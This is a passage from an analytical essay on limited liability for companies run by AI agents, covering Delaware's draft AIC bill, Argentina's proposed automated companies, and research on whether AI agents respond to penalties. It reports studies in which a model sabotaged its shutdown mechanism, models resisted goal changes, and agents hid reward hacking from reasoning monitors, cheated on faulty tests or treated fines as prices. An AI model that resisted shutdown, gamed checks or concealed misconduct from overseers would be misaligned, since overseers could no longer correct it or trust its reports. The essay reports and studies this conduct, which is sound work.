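The threshold of assets above which a company would buy the programme does not depend on the size of the harm. A company with slightly more than $10 million would buy it, even though a crash would still leave nearly half of the victims' losses unpaid. More expensive precautions have higher thresholds. At $360,000, the programme would still cost less than the $400,000 it saves society, but only a company with more than $18 million would buy it. A company would take every precaution worth taking only if its owners put the full $20 million at risk.

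These figures assume strict liability. Shavell showed that the threshold is lower under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. In the example, the programme would save a company 3 per cent of its assets instead of 2 per cent, and the threshold would fall to about $6.7 million. This is one argument for Petrin's reluctance to impose strict liability on all AI, although a company with $1 million would still be far below the threshold.

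A judgement-proof company may also do business that it should not do at all. If the fleet earns $100,000 a year before accident costs, the company with $1 million expects to keep $70,000 of it without the brake programme, while society loses $500,000 a year from running the vans.

### Evidence from polluters

Pat Akey and Ian Appel tested the theory on American factories in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up pollution from a subsidiary's plant. The parent is liable if it ran the plant itself, or if a court can "pierce the veil", or disregard the separation between a company and its owner. Courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents liable more easily, while others already applied a strict test, so the ruling gave some parents new protection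 and changed little for others.

Akey and Appel compared the two groups before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, although the factories were not producing more. The evidence suggested that the subsidiaries had invested less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, which correspond to the brake programme in the example. The size of the effect also varied with the risk of insolvency and with how companies paid their executives, as one would expect if the people in charge were responding to a cap on losses.

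An increase of 5 to 9 per cent is modest. The subsidiaries still had assets of their own to lose, regulators inspecting them and human managers running them, so the study measures what happens when one of several pressures weakens. An AI-run company with few assets could be free of several at once, so the estimate is probably better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

Owners may also arrange to have little at stake. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), estimated that the wish to escape liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Companies have many reasons to stay small, so this figure depends more on the researchers' assumptions than Akey and Appel's does.

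An AI manager would make the same manoeuvre cheaper. An owner who splits a business into twelve companies normally needs people to run them, and each of those people has a career and a reputation to protect. One AI model could run all twelve. A delivery company with $12 million in assets has enough to make the brake programme worthwhile. If its owner splits it into twelve companies, each has $1 million in assets and a twelfth of the vans. Each company's share of the programme costs $16,667 and cuts its chance of a crash by a sixth of a percentage point. Because cost and benefit have shrunk in proportion, a company still needs $10 million in assets for the programme to be worthwhile. None of the twelve buys it, although the vans, the roads and the total wealth are the same as before.

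### The company in the Delaware draft

The AIC would be a company with limited liability and a manager that has nothing of its own to lose. It is proposed in a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The bill defines an AI agent as software that decides and acts "without routine human supervision or intervention", and puts such an agent in charge of the company's business.

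Each AIC has exactly one owner, called the member. The member designates the AI manager and can change its structure and training. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business itself and designate a new AI agent within 30 days. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but under § 81-702 only the member may sue in the AIC's name. The member would therefore be the only person entitled to enforce its own duties, unless a court let someone else, such as a receiver, sue for the AIC. In an ordinary company, shareholders can at least try to bring a derivative suit against a careless director.

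AICs would at first exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets businesses try something new for a limited time under relaxed rules and official supervision. A committee chaired by Delaware's Secretary of State would admit applicants. Each test could last up to 24 months and the programme up to 30. The committee could exempt a participant from state rules if the agency in charge of each rule agreed. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

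These exemptions could remove a safeguard where it is most useful. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives the inability to pay for harm as a main reason to prefer regulation to liability. A rule that requires a monthly brake inspection applies equally to a company with $1 million and one with $100 million. If the committee waived such a rule for an AIC with few assets, neither regulation nor liability would give the owner much reason to inspect the brakes.

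Section 81-103 addresses a problem Petrin identified, which is that some wrongs require knowledge or intention and there may be no human who had either. The AIC is presumed to know any fact that its agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. If the agent could have worked out from its data that a van's brakes were failing, a court would presume that the company knew. The agent is also presumed to have intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. This second presumption does not mention omissions, so it would cover an order to postpone a service but might not apply if the agent never thought to schedule one.

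Both presumptions make it easier to win a lawsuit against the AIC, but neither increases what it can pay. The presumption of intention could even reduce the money available, because liability policies commonly exclude harm the insured intended, and an insurer might use the presumption to refuse a claim.

### The shield and its exceptions

Section 81-303 limits the member's liability. The AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone, and the member is not liable for them merely by being the member. Subsection (c) also protects the member against arguments that the AIC was the member's instrument or acted as its agent, but only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act.

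To have adequate capital, an AIC must be able to continue as a going concern, have sufficient capital for its business, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones (debts that depend on a future event), by more than a minimum capital amount. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash assets. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure and no method for choosing one.

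Even if the AIC has adequate capital, the member is liable in two situations. The first is when the member used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft's definition of "willful" includes a violation by someone who should have known that the law prohibited such conduct. A victim might argue that the presumptions about the agent's knowledge make the AIC's violation wilful and that the member "used" the AIC to commit it. The member would reply that using a company for a violation requires intent. The second situation is when the member caused or allowed the AIC to do business outside its stated purpose, and knew or should have known that the business was outside that purpose.

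The member also remains liable for its own conduct under other law. If it told the agent to cut maintenance costs and removed every limit on how, a victim could sue it for its own negligence, and § 81-303 would not bar the claim. This is probably the most practical way to reach the member's money, but the AI's independence makes it harder, because the victim has to show that the member itself, and not only the agent, did something wrong.

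A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacked adequate capital, broke the law or acted outside its purpose. During the sandbox, the official in charge could order dissolution directly. The threat of dissolution may matter to an owner with a profitable business, but it would not worry an owner whose AIC had debts that already exceeded its assets.

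### Whether the duty to top up capital undoes the shield

Section 81-402 requires the member to put in enough cash at the start and to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under § 81-403, the member owes those contributions to the AIC, and a creditor may enforce them on the AIC's behalf. If applied literally, these two sections would cancel most of § 81-303.

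Suppose the delivery AIC has $1 million in assets and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital amount at $500,000. The AIC's agent postpones the brake service, and the crash leaves the AIC owing $20 million. To be adequately capitalised again, the AIC needs more than $20.5 million in assets. The member must therefore contribute more than $19.5 million, and the victims, who are now creditors, can go to court to force it to contribute. They would then recover in full from the member, even though it is not liable under § 81-303.

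A member would have several answers. Section 81-303 excludes liability for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Subsection (c) measures capital at the time of the act, before the crash created the debt, and that timing would be pointless if the member had to cover the debt anyway. Once an AIC has dissolved, § 81-604 limits the remaining claimants' recovery from the member to the assets the member received after dissolution. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, that an AIC's owners, like those of any limited liability company, are not automatically liable for the business's debts.

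The victims could answer most of this. The phrase about contribution is standard wording from the uniform law on limited liability companies, where it is compatible with a member's duty to pay what she has promised, normally a fixed amount. The Delaware draft uses the same wording beside a duty that grows with the AIC's debts. The victims would add that they are enforcing a debt the member owes to the AIC, not holding the member liable for the AIC's debt to them. A court could rule for either side, because the wording of §§ 81-402 and 81-403 favours the victims but the evident purpose of the bill favours the member. The legislature would do well to state which result it intends.

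Even if the victims won on this point, they might recover little, because the member can be almost as poor as the AIC. Only an entity can apply to the sandbox, and the draft's definition excludes individuals. The member would typically be a Delaware corporation or limited liability company, whose owners also have limited liability. The duty to top up does not extend to those owners. Section 81-403 provides that the member's dissolution or inability to pay does not excuse it from the duty, but victims still cannot collect from a company with no assets.

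The draft's one defence against this is § 8005(c)(9), which requires an applicant to prove both that it is adequately capitalised and that the AIC will be. With a minimum of $500,000, a newly formed company with $600,000 in cash and no debts could plausibly pass. The draft does not expressly require the company to keep that money afterwards. General law would let creditors recover some payments that a member made to its owners while insolvent, and the committee could attach stricter conditions when approving an application.

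The next table applies the brake example to these possibilities.

| Who pays after the crash | Money within the victims' reach | Yearly saving from the brake programme | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AIC with $1 million, alone | $1 million | $20,000 | No |
| The same AIC and a member with $50 million that must top up | $20 million, the whole harm | $400,000 | Yes |
| The same AIC and a member with $600,000 that must top up | $1.6 million | $32,000 | No |
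| An AIC with $10 million, alone | $10 million | $200,000 | Breaks even |

The duty to top up therefore restores the incentive to take care only when the member has money. An owner who could choose would make a thinly funded company the member. The draft would also allow individuals to be members, which would matter if AICs continued after the sandbox ended. On the literal reading, an individual member would risk her house and savings, so her lawyer would advise her to form a company first to hold the membership.

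All of these incentives act on the member, who chooses the agent and its limits. The agent itself may or may not respond to the AIC's possible losses.

### How much capital would be enough

A high enough minimum would avoid the dispute about topping up, because the money would already be in the AIC. The last row of the table shows that the minimum would have to be $10 million for the brake programme, and $20 million to pay every victim. An AIC with $50,000 that sold translations might do no comparable harm. The draft excludes banking but no other dangerous business. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he answered "fair enough" and said he did not think a company would do that. To set the minimum for each business, the Secretary of State would need to know the likely harm, the available precautions and their cost, which is much of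 what a safety regulator would need to know.

A high minimum asset requirement can also exclude people whose activity would do more good than harm, as Shavell pointed out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005). A delivery company that earns $100,000 a year cannot keep $10 million in the bank. Liability insurance could cover the same loss for a yearly premium, but the draft makes insurance optional for an AIC.

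Experience with oil wells suggests that a modest financial requirement can still reduce harm considerably. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers arrange financial cover for their cleanup costs. Small producers had been able to leave those costs to the state by going bankrupt. After the rule took effect, small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The rule worked partly by making producers more careful and partly by removing those that could not afford to take more care. But Texas could estimate the cost of plugging a well from long experience, and nobody has comparable experience of the harm an AI-run company might do.

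A capital rule also needs someone to check that the company has enough capital. Under the draft, the AI agent may decide to pay money out to the member, and the AIC may rely on reasonable financial statements to conclude that it can afford the payment. If the agent underestimates the risk of a crash, it will overestimate how much the AIC can safely pay. State officials may inspect the AIC's records, and creditors may go to court, but a cyclist whom the van might hit in the future is not yet a creditor.

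People like the cyclist gain least from the sandbox's safeguards. An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", meaning an organisation that deals with it. Before dealing with a counterparty, it would have to disclose its owner's identity, the liability shield, the date the test would end and where to complain. A shop hiring the delivery AIC could read this and demand a deposit, a higher standard of service or proof of insurance. The cyclist would receive no disclosure and have no chance to demand such terms. An applicant would have to describe the risks to the public, but the draft requires the committee to be satisfied only about the protection of counterparties.

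### The argument over the AIC

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, published in Fortune, John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that software can already run a business and that a ban would fail. Nay had written in 2023 that several states had no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by an AI agent. If the United States offers no legal form for such businesses, the two expect the activity to move abroad or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court. An injured person can sue a company that has a name, a registered address and a log of its agent's actions. Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee.

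This is a good argument for registration. The logs would help a victim prove her case, and a local agent who must accept legal papers would spare her a search for the owner. But she also needs a defendant who can pay damages, and the argument does not show that the owner's losses should be capped. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez answer that the draft ties capital to liability. How far it does so depends on the unsettled reading of §§ 81-402 and 81-403 and on a minimum that nobody has set.

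An owner can already form an ordinary Delaware limited liability company, hand its daily business to an AI agent, and keep limited liability with no minimum capital and no duty to add capital later. The AIC is stricter than that, so critics who worry about AI behind a corporate shield should worry at least as much about the companies that already exist. But a stricter form attracts only owners who get something in return. Zeberkiewicz described the incentive as the opportunity to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. The AIC would also protect owners from being treated as the principal of the AI's company, and possibly offer some exemptions from regulation. Owners who wanted neither could choose not to form an AIC, and the state would learn nothing about them.

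Delaware also has a financial interest. According to Spotlight Delaware, company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting of the state's AI commission in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". That does not make the proposal wrong, but she would also set the minimum capital amount, and a high minimum would mean fewer registrations and less revenue.

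Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, pointed out that the draft would exempt the records that participants submit to the state from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The committee would have to publish a final report, but could do so as late as six months after the last test. In the meantime, customers, journalists and possible victims could not use the Act to find out how much capital an AIC had reported or what had gone wrong. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make participants more candid with officials. But it also weakens the other consequences that could discipline an AIC, because customers cannot leave over a failure they do not know about.

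TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026 to request documents about the AIC. According to Quinn, the proposal was still a draft on 19 November, and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, had said that legislators would not consider it until 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber, because it includes a new tax and fees.

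### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed a broader scheme, with no sandbox. In May 2026 it sent Congress the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), a bill to replace the companies law in force since 1972. The bill contains two types of company that an AI might run.

The simpler form is the "automated company" of article 14. Any type of company qualifies if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other people for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable to third parties, with its own assets, for damage its systems cause. Under article 18, its members risk only what they agreed to contribute, even when the company owes wages or taxes.

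The other form is a company modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that runs itself through rules written in software, usually on a blockchain. The text requires several people to be involved, although some press accounts describe companies with no human behind them. A DAO needs at least one human legal representative, who binds it whenever an act requires a person. If the DAO has to register with the financial intelligence agency, one of its representatives must serve as compliance officer. The DAO also needs a promoter, the person who sets it up, and only members whose identity has been established may hold shares.

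Few of these people would owe anything after a crash. The representative is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of her powers, or a breach of the law, the statutes or her instructions. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes the promoter as having unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Article 262 limits that liability to debts incurred to set up and register the company, and releases the promoter once the registered company has taken them over. Being the promoter would not by itself make her liable to the cyclist.

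Two other groups, directors and the company's members or controllers, are more exposed. The Next Web reports legal commentary that directors would still have to answer for the conduct of any AI system they set up or oversee. That would leave a human in the position of a Delaware director, but without Delaware's case law. Article 3 lets a court set aside the company's separate personality and hold its members or controllers liable when somebody uses the company to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate the rights of others. The claimant need not prove an intention to defraud. An injured cyclist might argue that running a fleet of vans through a company with almost no money frustrates her rights. But courts must apply the power restrictively, and the article does not mention inadequate capital.

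Neither article 14 nor the rules on DAOs set a minimum capital, require insurance or oblige members to top up the company's funds. Registration also involves less screening. A Delaware committee could refuse an AIC it considered too dangerous or underfunded. An Argentine registry would have 24 hours to register a simplified company once its papers were in order, and article 2 forbids registries to add conditions. In the brake example, the owner of an automated company with $1 million would gain $20,000 a year from the $200,000 programme, unless a court is likely to apply article 3.

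### Harari's objection and the government's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early company with tradable shares. According to The Next Web, Harari answered that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and afterwards ruled the region as a private empire. He also argued that an AI may behave recklessly because it cannot go to prison.

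Milei signed the government's reply, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He mainly argues that legal personality gives an activity identifiable assets that a court can seize. If AI-run companies are riskier than others, he argues, it matters more to know which assets are available to meet claims against them. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection. He replies to the example of the Dutch East India Company that its abuses came from powers of government, including military force, that the state had delegated to it. He adds that an automated company would have no such powers and that a court could dissolve it.

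The historical point is fair, since nothing in the draft gives an automated company an army. The argument about assets conflates limited liability with legal personality, which allows a company to own property and be sued. The law can grant one without the other, and in many countries a general partnership has legal personality but not limited liability. Milei's argument is a reason to give an AI-run business legal personality, but not to limit its owners' liability. Someone who sets an AI agent to work through a limited liability company risks only what she contributed to it, whereas without the company she would risk everything she owned. A victim then has an identifiable company to sue, but may lose the chance to recover damages from a richer owner.

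Milei also finds a contradiction in Harari's account of punishment. Harari said that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI and that it would do everything to avoid it. Milei concludes that an AI manager would have more at stake than a human executive and would probably be more cautious and law-abiding. Even if an AI tries to avoid bankruptcy, the judgement-proof problem limits how much this helps. Either a $2 million accident or a $20 million one would bankrupt a company with $1 million, so the fear of bankruptcy gives it no reason to prefer the smaller accident. A manager determined to avoid bankruptcy would also have a reason to conceal an accident that might cause it.

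Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The draft conflicts with that view less directly than the publicity suggests, because under article 14 the legal person is the company, and the AI is something the company uses. The Delaware draft also separates the two, although it treats the agent as a "person" for the purposes of managing the company.

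Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He said he saw no reason to think that such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The plan drew objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Experts interviewed by the news agency EFE called it a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (Pessarini 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*). Pessarini's report, dated 27 September, still described the plan as a bill.

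A competing bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, would also modernise company law and allow new technological structures, but it would require identifiable people to be responsible. That would address Harari's complaint about the missing human, but it would bring back the problem with personal liability, because the cyclist's claim would depend on how much money the named person had and whether that person could have prevented the crash.

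## Whether an AI manager can respond to penalties

Even if directors almost never pay and owners can keep their stake small, liability might still work through the AI agent. The agent makes the decisions, and it might make safer ones if it expected to be penalised for unsafe ones.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the condition for deterrence in 1968. As Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, summarise it, a rational actor complies when the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain from breaking the rule. Write *p* for the chance of the penalty, *F* for its size and *G* for the gain. The penalty deters when

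*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose the delivery company has $1 million and could save $300,000 by falsifying its brake inspection records, with a 20 per cent chance that an inspector finds out. Whatever fine the law sets, the company cannot pay more than it has (it is "judgement-proof" beyond $1 million), so its expected loss is at most 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000, which is less than it saves. Even if a court could also take back the $300,000, the expected loss would be only $260,000. If the court could take only the $1 million, inspectors would have to catch more than 30 per cent of such frauds to deter the company.

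If a human runs the company instead, and she could go to prison for the fraud and considers that as bad as losing $2 million, the expected loss becomes 0.2 × ($1,000,000 + $2,000,000) = $600,000, twice the gain. This assumes that she treats the company's money as her own, as an owner-manager would. An employee might not care about the company's $1 million, but she would still face an expected loss of $400,000 in return for whatever part of the saving she received as a bonus. If an AI agent replaces her, the $2 million is no longer part of the calculation unless the agent has something of its own to lose.

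The inequality relies on several conditions that are easy to take for granted with people. Someone has to trace the violation to whoever decided on it, so *p* is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of blaming the right party. *F* cannot exceed what that party has. Deterrence depends on the offender's estimates of both numbers before it acts, so a penalty it has never heard of counts as zero. Finally, the offender's choice has to change when the expected penalty exceeds the gain.

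| Deterrence requires | Human executive | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable offender | One body and one name | A registered name, though owners can register many | Unclear, since one model may run as thousands of copies |
| Something to lose | Savings, liberty, career, reputation | Its assets and future business | Owns nothing, but may need the company's resources for its task |
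| Foresight | Usually knows roughly what the law forbids | Depends on its managers | Can reason about a penalty it knows of, but may not remember the last one |
| Choices that respond | New England bankers took fewer risks when their own wealth was exposed | Factories polluted more once their parent companies gained protection | Some models respond and others do not |

### Finding the offender

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identification. Thin identity links an AI system's act to a responsible human, much as banking rules link a payment to a known customer. Thick identity sorts AI systems into units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit whose goals led to the act.

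In their example, a householder lets an AI agent speed up his internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and uses cheap agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because his network has been running through a defence contractor's. The cheap agents no longer exist, and no one recognises the agent that approved the connection. Thin identity would lead investigators to a person. If that person could not have prevented the intrusion, investigators would also need to know which AI to penalise. It might be one copy, the original and all seventeen copies, or the whole collection of agents and models.

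Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show the danger of wrongly deciding who counts as a separate offender. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If the twins are happy as long as one of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law should therefore treat the twins as two offenders if they are indifferent to each other, and as one if they share a purpose.

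Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The evidence is slight, because telling a model that it "will never run again" might also prompt it to imitate machines in science fiction. But if they are right, a fine on one delivery company would matter little to a model that ran eleven other delivery companies with the same aims.

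### What an AI could lose

Making an AI system a legal person would not by itself give it anything to lose. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing".

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it. An agent running a physics simulation may predict that a looser error tolerance will hide a fault, and loosen it anyway because its task is to finish the run. A scientist who did the same would know that it could damage her career. The agent has no career, and a language model often retains nothing from one call to the next unless developers add a memory system.

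Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that shutdown is a weaker threat than it appears. They consider future AI systems that can plan as well as people and have goals their developers did not intend. Developers would want to switch off or reprogram such a system even if it behaved well. The system would expect this, so threatening to shut it down for misconduct would add little. In Becker's terms, *F* is how much worse off the punishment leaves an offender than it would otherwise have been. If the delivery agent has a 90 per cent chance of being replaced by a newer model whatever it does, shutdown for fraud is a tenth of the penalty it would be for an agent sure of staying.

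Salib and Goldstein would therefore let such systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that they have something to lose. But DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. He thinks deterrence could work only if the sanctions were reliable and gave the system no new reason to evade control, and the o3 result suggests that would be hard to achieve.

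### How a penalty could reach the agent

A penalty could affect the delivery agent's decision if the agent knows that fraud carries a fine and weighs the fine against what the fraud would save. It could also work through retraining, if the developer learns of the fraud and adjusts the model to make further fraud less likely. Or the owner could replace the agent.

Becker's condition applies only to an agent that reasons about the penalty in advance. DeBardeleben classes retraining as engineering feedback, because it changes the system later and puts no pressure on it when it chooses. Arbel and colleagues reply that training consists of rewards and penalties, which build responses to incentives into the model. But a court that fines the delivery company does not retrain the model. The developer would have to do that, and it may never hear of the case.

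Retraining can also teach concealment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes work in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and detect cheating on coding tasks. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, strongly trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found concealment even when training penalised only a model's final actions, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. In Becker's terms, the training lowered *p*, the probability of being caught, without ending the violations.

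Replacement works as a filter even if the agent doesn't understand it. It deters only an agent that foresees it, and even that agent may not obey. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models resisted attempts to change their goals. An agent that expected to be retrained or replaced for fraud might hide the fraud.

### Telling an agent about a fine

Okamoto and colleagues tested whether AI agents take a fine into account. They gave twelve language models the job of a company's purchasing assistant and asked each to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation covered purchases above $1,000 and, in its strictest wording, required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so complying cost an extra $2,400 and meant slower delivery.

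Some versions of the instructions mentioned no fine, while others specified a fine and described the risk of an audit in words. The last column below shows the minimum probability of an audit at which a company that cared only about money would comply.

| Risk of an audit | Fine | Chance of a fine above which compliance is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | None, since even a certain fine only equals the saving |
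| "Possible" | $4,800 | 50 per cent |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 33 per cent |

Ten of the twelve models always complied when the wording was strict and no fine was mentioned. Adding the smallest fine reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4's from 100 to 48 per cent, while five models stayed at 100. The largest fine brought Gemini back to 100. Under a milder wording, which stated only that a regulation existed, the smallest fine lowered compliance in half the models, including a fall from 93 to 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5. The drops given here are large, but small differences mean little because each combination had at most 25 usable trials.

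Gemini clearly responded when a fine was mentioned, much as Becker would predict, but Becker's condition cannot explain why it obeyed when nobody mentioned a penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of daycare centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave the amounts of fines out of such a model's instructions. That may be enough for a purchasing assistant, but an agent that ran a whole company could look up the fine.

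The fine in this experiment would have fallen on the company, not the agent. The results therefore suggest that some agents take their employer's losses into account, which is useful for company liability, but they are not evidence that an agent would respond to a threat to itself. Other instructions could also outweigh the fine. With the milder wording and the smallest fine, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time once a user said the purchase was urgent. An owner could cancel much of a fine's effect with one sentence about saving money, since a board policy that put cost first cut compliance to 4 per cent or less in five models, whatever the fine.

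*Law in Silico* (2025) found a clearer deterrent pattern. Simulated crime fell steadily as the researchers described harsher consequences, and reached zero in all three scenarios once serious consequences were likely. But the models were playing inhabitants of a particular country, so the result shows that they have learned how punishment is supposed to affect people. A model can reproduce that effect in a role without restraining itself when it runs a company.

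### Punishing an agent that has already offended

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a simulated town of agents based on xAI's Grok. The agents could steal, punch one another and burn down buildings, and in some runs they could report a crime and have the offender sanctioned. Sanctions did not change what offenders did next. In one of their studies, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also targeted the agents who had reported them.

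Better proof may have reduced crime among the rest of the population. When a signed record of every action was available, 92 per cent of reports were proven, compared with 42 per cent when they relied on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. The researchers attribute the reduction to the other agents, because the main offender kept offending as before.

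That offender, whose prompt had set it on this course, committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes in the study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The finding that sanctions fail therefore applies mainly to one character played by one model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the record-keeping system they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run. The same system could block crimes before they took effect. With strict rules, it refused 341 attempts across 18 runs, and none succeeded.

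A test with a different kind of punishment supports the same conclusion. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a game in which four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and may put some into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor loses 0.6. Letting players punish one another raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens among people, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among AI agents at every model size tested. The punishment an agent received in one round also had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next.

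Together with the purchasing experiment, these results suggest that some agents respond much more to a penalty described in their instructions than to one they have just suffered. Someone might therefore have to write a past fine into an AI manager's instructions, though a human manager who had paid it would need no reminder. But the experiments used different models and tasks, and nobody has compared the two kinds of penalty directly.

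### Learning from what happened to others

Most people never pay a large fine, so they learn about penalties from those who do. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, news that another company had been fined made some models much more compliant. With the milder wording and the smallest fine, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent and Gemini's from 12 to 80 per cent. News that another company had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in two models.

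Vaid found that seeing another agent's misconduct can make agents more likely to misbehave, even when that misconduct fails. He gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to write code to get round it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

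Marking the cheat as a failure, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance, only cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code caught almost every cheat, approving just 1 of 172, but 59 of 172 agents (about a third) still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record.

This does not refute Becker, because rejection was the only sanction. Correct code could not pass the faulty test, so an agent risked little by trying the cheat. A fine might have deterred more cheating. But the experiment shows how detection can fail to deter when agents lose little by being caught, and Vaid's explanation, that the record showed agents a method, applies to fines as well. The purchasing agents learned from another company's fine that the rule mattered, but not how to evade it, whereas a rejected cheat came with working code. If the delivery company's agents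 shared a log of everything that had been tried, a forged inspection record might spread through it along with the news that an inspector had caught the forgery.

Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a fresh problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time. It is reassuring that a bad habit mostly disappears at a handover, but a lesson learned from a penalty might disappear too.

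Compliance varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Across Okamoto and colleagues' twelve models, overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's rate. An owner who tests several models before appointing one may therefore prevent more violations than a regulator who raises the fine. This is a reason to keep some liability on the owner, regardless of what the agent can feel or foresee.

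### The argument for A-corps

Arbel and colleagues think the law can make AI managers respond to liability without finding out what goes on inside them. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI systems. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, a secret digital code that authorises the company's actions. The manager can give other AI systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anything done with a valid permission is legally the company's act, and the company cannot argue in its defence that a subordinate exceeded its instructions.

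1. AI agents pursue goals and change course when one route becomes more costly than another.
2. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources, above all the computing power it runs on.
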